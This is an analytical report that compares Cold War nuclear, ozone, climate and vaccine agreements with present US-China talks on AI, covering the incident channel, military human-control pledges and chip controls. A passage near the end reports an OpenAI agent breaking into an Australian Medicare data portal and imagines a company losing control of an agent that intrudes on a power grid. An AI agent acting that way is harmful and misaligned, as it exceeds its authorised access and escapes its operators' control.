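*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, was frank about American interests. Its chapter on the transition acknowledged that the American monopoly could not last and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The United States would therefore be trading away an advantage it was going to lose. The report left the order of the steps to negotiators, though it recognized that the order might decide whether other countries accepted the plan. It also pointed out that America's atomic plants would stay in America throughout the transition,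 so the United States would be well placed if the plan broke down, which was more reassuring to Washington than to Moscow.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Baruch made the plan tougher and friendlier to private business, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He presented his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a three-page alternative, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946).

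| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns and runs them | Mostly private, with licenses and inspections | No special control |
| Plants that could make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them but promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages, on a schedule to be negotiated | Given up once controls and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months |
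| Violations | Other countries get a warning and can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

The order of its steps was a major reason the Baruch Plan failed. According to Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs only when an adequate control system was operating, but one of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners map its resources while American factories kept producing bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards, its secret scientific progress and its secret uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have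 learned what it wanted and then walked away.

Gromyko's draft was just as lopsided, since it also required the other side to go first. The United States would have had to destroy its arsenal almost at once, while the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy and could have kept its mines and laboratories.

In public they argued mostly about the veto. Baruch said that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time to wait for a deadlocked Security Council. Critics, including Wallace and Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the council's permission. By then Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so it was hard for him to back down.

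The Soviet Union's stated position was more flexible than it first appeared. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last months of 1946. A scientific adviser had warned in October that Moscow seemed to oppose inspection altogether. On November 7 Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported that in December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But the cables don't show that Stalin wanted an agreement. He also had an interest in looking reasonable while his scientists worked on a bomb.

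On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan, although the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

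Neither government thought it badly needed a deal. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and to stay ahead after that. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 and thought he could catch up, or rely on a larger army in the meantime. He had his first bomb in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to make refusing a deal worse for him. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, which is close to the thinking behind MAIM.

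Historians disagree about whether anything could have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure had more than enough causes, and that wiser or better-informed officials would probably have failed too. They also cite a historian who suspects that Baruch's terms were an obvious propaganda ploy, and another who speculates that if Stalin had died in 1945, a new Soviet leader might have been more accommodating. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. He may well have been right, but Baruch's offer was a poor test of that claim, because Stalin would have had to expose his program before the Americans gave up anything important. The world had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

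### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful atomic technology without waiting for disarmament. Through the resulting program, Atoms for Peace, the United States gave other countries reactors, fuel and training in exchange for promises to use them peacefully.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five recognized nuclear powers agreed to help the other members with civilian technology and to work toward disarmament, while the others agreed never to seek nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *The NPT at 50*). Argentina's diplomats called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". The treaty describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" and requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of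 Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

Many governments expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly without a treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. China's first test, in 1964, surprised both Washington and Moscow and pushed them to work together on the treaty. Coe and Vaynman have argued that the two superpowers colluded to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons. The superpowers could cooperate fairly easily because the treaty restrained other countries much more than it restrained them.

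It is hard to show that the treaty itself reduced proliferation, because countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing, and it then appears in the data as a success for the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

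Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by comparing treaty members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. If those chances held for ten years and each year were independent, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with about one in nine members. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so countries can't be matched perfectly, but CSIS notes that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

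The inspections have a mixed record too. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, an NPT member, had a secret nuclear weapons program and might have been less than a year from its first test. IAEA inspectors had been checking that the sites Iraq declared were peaceful. Afterward the agency also committed to looking for undeclared sites, and 133 countries have since accepted a protocol that makes this easier. Even so, inspectors largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

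Peaceful nuclear aid sometimes helped recipients develop nuclear explosives, as its critics had feared. Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a research reactor, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960 and later produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, according to the Nuclear Museum. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the reactor's safeguards as lax.

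Others saw the danger before India's nuclear test on May 18, 1974. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American diplomatic cable dated that day, says that India promised in 1956 to use the heavy water for peaceful purposes and that Washington reminded India of this in 1970. In 1972 Canadian regulators thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain it away as scrap or processing losses. India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so by its own account it hadn't broken the promise. It had never joined the NPT, and suppliers had provided the reactor long before they agreed on common rules for such exports.

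Political scientists still argue about how typical India was. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, disagrees, at least about nuclear energy programs. More than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the mid-1950s. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had nuclear energy programs, and only Argentina had a working power reactor.

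Miller argues that reactors make it politically harder for a country to build a bomb, though he accepts that they make it technically easier. A public reactor program attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and a country that depends on imported fuel has a lot to lose if suppliers cut it off. He credits the threat of a cutoff with helping to keep Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan from building weapons.

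These findings are more compatible than they first seem, because Fuhrmann counts all kinds of civilian help, including training that nobody can take back, while Miller focuses mostly on power stations, which need fuel year after year. Fuhrmann also worked on both the finding that civilian help makes proliferation more likely and the finding that treaty membership makes it less likely. The sensible conclusion is that suppliers should give help they can cut off, but this works only while they act together. Miller warns that as the American nuclear industry shrinks, buyers can turn to suppliers such as Russia that ask for fewer promises.

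### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran belonged to the NPT and said it was enriching uranium for peaceful use. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, usually 3 to 5 percent of the uranium in power station fuel, and about 90 percent of the uranium in bombs. By 2013 Iran had thousands of centrifuges that could enrich uranium to either level. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cut back its program. In return, they would lift sanctions that had roughly halved its oil exports and tied up about $100 billion of its money abroad.

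| | Before the deal | Under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | Over 9,000 kg |
| Time to make enough material for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | About a year | A week or two |

Iran also had to cut its enrichment machines from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which only 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium. The limit on machines was to last ten years, and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile were to last fifteen. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete before most of the sanctions ended in January 2016.

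Without a deal, the Obama administration expected either an Iranian bomb or a war to prevent one, and Iran's leaders expected sanctions to keep doing severe damage to their economy. In 1946, by contrast, neither Truman nor Stalin thought he would be badly off without a deal.

The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal addressed the problems that Baruch had raised. IAEA inspectors could monitor the enrichment plants continuously, the centrifuge workshops for 20 years, and the supply of uranium from the mines for 25 years. If they suspected a secret site, Iran could delay them for at most 24 days: 14 to settle the matter with them, seven for an eight-member commission to decide if that failed, and three for Iran to comply. Five votes were enough to order access, so Iran, Russia and China could not together block an inspection. If any government in the deal complained that Iran was seriously violating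 it, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, whereas Baruch had feared that vetoes would protect violators.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, apart from two occasions in 2016 when its stock of heavy water was slightly over the limit. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported, and he expected new sanctions to force Iran to accept better terms. The deal had not changed, but the American president now thought having no deal was better, so in his judgment it was no longer win-win.

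The United States lost very little directly by leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Boeing lost a large aircraft order, but most American companies had never been able to trade with Iran under the deal. Britain, France and Germany set up a special channel for payments to Iran to preserve the deal. The channel completed only one transaction, because European companies feared losing access to American banks and customers much more than losing business with Iran. The United States alone could therefore stop most of the worldwide trade that Iran had been promised.

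Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then broke them a step at a time. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. That month Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the 30-day procedure, and UN sanctions returned in September. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran.

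Supporters of the deal blame the American withdrawal for what followed. Critics reply that Iran was only waiting for the limits to expire and that its new income would have paid for missiles and militias in the meantime. Nobody can know what Iran would have done in 2030. But the limits held while both sides observed the deal, and seven years of pressure after the withdrawal produced no better agreement.

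Obama never submitted the Iran nuclear agreement to the Senate as a treaty because it could not have won the two-thirds vote it needed. In March 2015, before the deal was finished, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's negotiators knew this and accepted the deal anyway. They may have hoped that it would win over its American opponents once it was working. New benefits sometimes win over opponents, but hardly any of this deal's benefits went to Americans who could have defended it.

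### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in it over Antarctica every spring. Two years later two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon tightened it, with rich countries agreeing to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

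The United States had an unusually strong reason to sign the Montreal Protocol. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares official American estimates made at the time. The protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancers, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States cut CFCs and no other country did, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is the better choice whatever others do. The exact figures are open to doubt, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 to change that conclusion.

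Other countries had less to gain, and some could have profited by taking over the business that members gave up. So members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries outside the protocol. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers these trade restrictions central to the treaty's success.

Suppose joining costs a country 5, and losing trade in these goods with every other country would cost it 8. If countries making up a quarter of that market have joined, staying out costs only 2, so the country stays out. If three-quarters of the market has joined, staying out costs 6, so it joins. Once members make up more than about 63 percent of the market, joining costs less than staying out, and every country wants to join. The trade restrictions then rarely have to be used, because there are no outsiders left to punish.

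China and India still might have stayed out, because their own markets were so large and their people were just starting to buy refrigerators. They asked why they should pay for damage that rich countries had done. In 1990 members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They started it with $160 million and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and neither group can approve spending without the other. The fund has since paid out around $4 billion, a tiny fraction of the estimated benefits.

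Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Governments report their own CFC production, but cheating can be detected because CFCs escape into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists noticed that atmospheric CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected, and they worked out that somebody had been making it since about 2012. A year later another team traced roughly half of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Detection took about six years, which was acceptable because a few years of illegal CFC production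 does slight and reversible harm, but six years of secret AI training might give one country a decisive lead.

Unlike Barrett, Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to panels of industry experts who kept finding that companies could replace the chemicals sooner and more cheaply than expected. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The two explanations are compatible, because trade restrictions made countries join and cheap substitutes made them willing to tighten the rules afterward.

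Ten years after Montreal, governments tried to do the same for the climate. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Poorer countries, including China, had no limits. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Later research puts the damage from climate change much higher, but American politicians were using estimates like these. Before the talks finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

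President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Canada left in 2011, when it was far over its target. The protocol had no trade restrictions against countries outside it, and those countries could gain from staying out, since factories might move there to escape the limits. Such restrictions would have been difficult to add because almost every product involves burning fuel at some stage. Most countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits from others, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990.

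The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both offered protection from a shared danger, but governments expected to lose more by staying out of Montreal. A country that did so faced skin cancer and lost trade, while one that stayed out of Kyoto would keep its cheap energy and suffer from climate change about as much as if it had joined.

### COVAX

In the spring of 2020, nobody knew which COVID-19 vaccine would work, or whether any would. Rich and poor countries therefore had a common interest in pooling their money to buy shares in many vaccines, which would protect each country against having bet on the wrong one. COVAX, run mainly by the vaccine alliance Gavi, the World Health Organization and a research fund called CEPI, offered them a way to do this. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX would supply every country at the same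 pace until each had enough for 20 percent of its people.

COVAX wanted rich countries to buy vaccines through its pool and wait their turn, so that nurses in Lagos would be vaccinated before healthy young adults in London. But it also let members sign their own contracts with manufacturers without penalty.

Rich countries joined COVAX but also bought COVID-19 vaccines separately. By November 2020, according to a study by Anthony So and Joshua Woo in the *BMJ*, governments had reserved nearly 7.5 billion doses. Just over half were for rich countries with 14 percent of the world's population, which gave them more than six times as many doses per person as everyone else. Britain and Canada, both of which supported COVAX, each reserved enough to vaccinate their people several times over. The United States stayed out of COVAX until President Biden took office in 2021, then became its largest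 donor.

These governments knew they could do better without relying on the pool, because they could pay early and several had vaccine factories at home or in closely allied countries. COVAX was useful insurance for them in the summer of 2020, when every vaccine might still fail. By the end of that year several vaccines had succeeded, and the insurance was worth very little to them. Poorer countries stayed because they had no such alternative.

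COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government kept the institute's doses in the country, and exports to COVAX did not resume until November. Many of the doses that rich countries donated arrived with little notice and close to their expiry dates. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. It had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

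Opinions of COVAX depend on what it is compared with. In a 2021 article for *The Lancet*, the journalist Ann Danaiya Usher called it a beautiful idea that had fallen short because it relied on rich countries' willingness to share. Gavi compares it with having no scheme at all, and estimates that its vaccines prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Ghana received its first COVAX doses 78 days after Britain began vaccinating, which was quick by the standards of earlier pandemics. COVAX did a great deal of good as a charity, but it failed almost at once as a bargain in which rich countries would limit their own purchases. No inspectors were needed to detect the failure, because governments announced what they bought.

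### Why two of the deals lasted

The NPT and the Montreal Protocol survived mainly because the most powerful countries wanted what the treaties required. The United States would have cut CFCs even if no other country had, and both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, so neither had to be offered extra benefits to accept its own obligations. The Iran deal, by contrast, lasted only as long as the American president thought it was better than pressuring Iran. Rich countries stopped being willing to wait their turn for vaccines as soon as waiting seriously harmed them.

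The lasting deals also gave members a continuing benefit that they could lose. A country that broke the NPT risked losing its reactor fuel, and one that left the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. India already had its reactor and heavy water by 1960, so it could stop honoring the restrictions without losing them. Iran's main benefit could be lost too, but Washington could stop it at any time for reasons unrelated to cheating. A recurring benefit sustains a deal only if the supplier has a reason to keep providing it.

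Good verification by itself did little to determine whether agreements lasted. Inspectors knew more about Iran's nuclear program than about almost any other, but the deal still collapsed. The Montreal Protocol lasted for decades with governments reporting their own compliance and scientists monitoring the atmosphere.

| Case | What it resembles in AI | Where the resemblance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A shared project or a halt that includes both the United States and China | Companies build AI, and both countries already have it |
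| NPT | American and Chinese AI services for countries that agree not to build frontier AI | Suppliers can stop shipping fuel, but cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded |
| Iran deal | Chips for China in exchange for inspected limits on training | China is far stronger than Iran and could retaliate |
| Montreal Protocol | A halt that denies chips to outsiders | Giving up CFCs cost no country its military advantage, and secret training leaves nothing in the air |
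| COVAX | A promise to share scarce computing power or early access | Extra vaccines did not make a rival country more powerful |

The NPT is therefore an encouraging precedent for the easier half of the problem, which is keeping other countries from building superintelligence. Washington and Beijing might well agree on that, as Washington and Moscow once agreed about the bomb. But the superpowers went on racing each other for another twenty years after they drafted the NPT. The Baruch Plan is a closer comparison for an agreement by Washington and Beijing to limit their own programs. It is a discouraging one, because the plan failed even though its negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Two destroyed cities had shown everyone what the weapon could do, Washington and Moscow had just won a war as allies, and Moscow had no bomb to give up.

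Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to be cautious about this comparison. It is a single case, and great powers now know more about each other and depend on each other more than they did in 1946. Cooperation on AI is also harder because AI already earns a great deal of money, its accidents are more difficult to picture, and its uses are harder to check from outside than nuclear tests.

The most important difference on their list seems to be that more nuclear bombs add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack. The race that followed the Baruch Plan's failure therefore eventually settled into an uneasy balance, and the world survived without a deal. Nobody can yet see a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a military, so a failed agreement on AI might not leave the two countries in a balance.

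If so, and if both governments believed it, they would have more reason to reach an agreement than Truman and Stalin did. AI would then be closer to the ozone case, where a government could see that restraint was in its own interest. Ozone negotiators also had an acceptable substitute to offer. Today's AI systems might be a substitute for superintelligence, since a halt like the one MIRI proposes would let countries keep them. But DuPont's customers only needed a chemical that kept their refrigerators cold, while today's systems may not provide what governments want from superintelligence.

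## What have the United States and China been able to agree on AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The two governments have not agreed to any limits on chips, training runs or research, which Plan A and MIRI's halt would require.

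| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Who has confirmed it | What they left undefined | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To discuss AI | Both | What the talks should produce | No regular series followed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both | What counts as human control | Nobody checks it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "consensus" on AI, by China's account | China | Nearly everything | Talks on AI followed in September |
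| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both | What an incident is and who answers | No public sign that anyone has used the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans stay involved in major military actions | The United States | "Major" and "involved" | Nobody checks it |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials held the first formal session in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the officials probably did not discuss who decides on a nuclear launch. At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this, and the Chinese government's summary included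 the same point.

Neither government explained what human control requires. A president could make the final decision and still depend on AI to tell him whether missiles were on the way. The promise included no inspections, but it may not need them. Neither leader had much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so either government could keep the promise without giving up anything it wanted, whatever its rival did. That probably helped Biden get the promise while Beijing was resisting formal talks about its nuclear arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at 500 warheads and expected to pass 1,000 by 2030.

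### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in sales of American farm goods, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Chinese accounts of the meeting give AI more attention. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the summit made the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. In July, China's foreign ministry was ready to work with Washington to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识* (2026) from the Chinese state news site 中国网.

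The leaders may have discussed AI without settling anything that Washington thought worth announcing. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* finds only "uncertain promise" in the new consultation channels that came out of the visit.

### The incident channel

The agreement that both sides have published began in Manhattan on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump's lead official on China, proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

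China's commerce ministry called this round the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which suggests that the Geneva talks had left little to build on. 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a Chinese state radio report, places the dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. This helps because the trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs.

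Xi then came to Washington for a state visit, and on September 26 both governments published what they had agreed. 央视新闻's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from Chinese state television, lists eight points. In the seventh, the two governments agree to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) is almost the same, but says "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In American statements, SI therefore means AI in general, including today's systems.

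The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious when only Washington reports what the two presidents have agreed.

Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asking whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. If a stolen model counts, Washington could use the channel mainly to make accusations. If only loss of control counts, a government would be using it to admit that one of its companies had made a dangerous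 mistake.

The channel is meant to help with a problem from RAND's robot insurgency exercise, in which players could not tell who or what was behind a cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, thinks a hotline could be a step in the right direction, but asks how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

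A phone call alone would do little to show whether an AI incident was an attack or an accident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into an American power company, and Washington thinks it equally likely that China attacked or that a Chinese company lost control of its agent. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. If Beijing would make that call 90 percent of the time after an accident, but also 60 percent of the time after an attack, the call should lower Washington's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 40 percent. Now suppose the rules require the caller to hand over the agent's logs and help shut it down. If Beijing would do this 90 percent of the time after an accident, but only 10 percent after an attack, the estimate should fall to 10 percent. Most of the channel's value therefore depends on details that the two governments have left open.

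A government also can't report what it doesn't know. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an American company took that long to disclose a break-in by its agent at a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well discover it first and assume it was a deliberate attack. The other government also has to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined its request for a call between the two defense chiefs.

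### Humans in military decisions

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on November 10, said he hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. Testing may be the most useful item for any later deal, because two governments can hardly agree on a limit to dangerous capabilities if they measure those capabilities differently.

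A week later, Bessent was due to meet He in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) lists safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel as topics for the meeting, and reports that the talks so far had produced few tangible results. As far as news reports show, neither government has since announced an agreement on testing or said that the channel is working. It is also unclear whether officials counted this meeting as the dialogue's November round or held a separate one.

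The new item from Shenzhen emerged in a television interview. Trump and Xi met on November 19, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
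- AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These are different rules. A ship's defense system that shoots down incoming missiles without a sailor's approval would break the broadest version but probably neither of the others. A general who approves one order and then lets ten thousand drones choose their own targets would satisfy the narrowest.

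VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In Chinese accounts such as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, a broader and vaguer idea. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

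The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it has weaker support, since both governments published the earlier one. It would also be harder to keep, because waiting for a human can lose a battle, while it does little harm before a nuclear launch that nobody wants to make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make.

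The United States is moving in the same direction. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Both militaries are building systems that a strict version of the understanding would restrict. A strict version would also be more like a prisoner's dilemma than the nuclear promise is. Each side could gain by letting its machines act first, and inspectors would struggle to tell from examining a drone whether a human had approved its target.

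### Chips, copying and export controls

While setting up these talks, the two governments kept restricting each other's access to AI. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The dispute is largely about *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. On September 8, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the incident channel, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports.

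Distillation is common and is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. Washington is unlikely to drop the issue. One American official told Reuters that the government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

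On October 16, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use Chinese AI through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

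On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued the largest new American measure, a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to the best American chips. Companies that could not buy these chips had been renting them in data centers in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent had pushed for action for months and got it just hours before he left for Asia with Trump. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is therefore responsible for the rule while also negotiating AI safety with China.

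China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a license, but Bessent says it has ordered few while it tries to develop its own. That weakens one of the simplest possible deals, in which the United States would sell China chips in return for limits on how China uses them. China would want more advanced chips than the H200, and Bessent told CNBC that he expected no change in policy.

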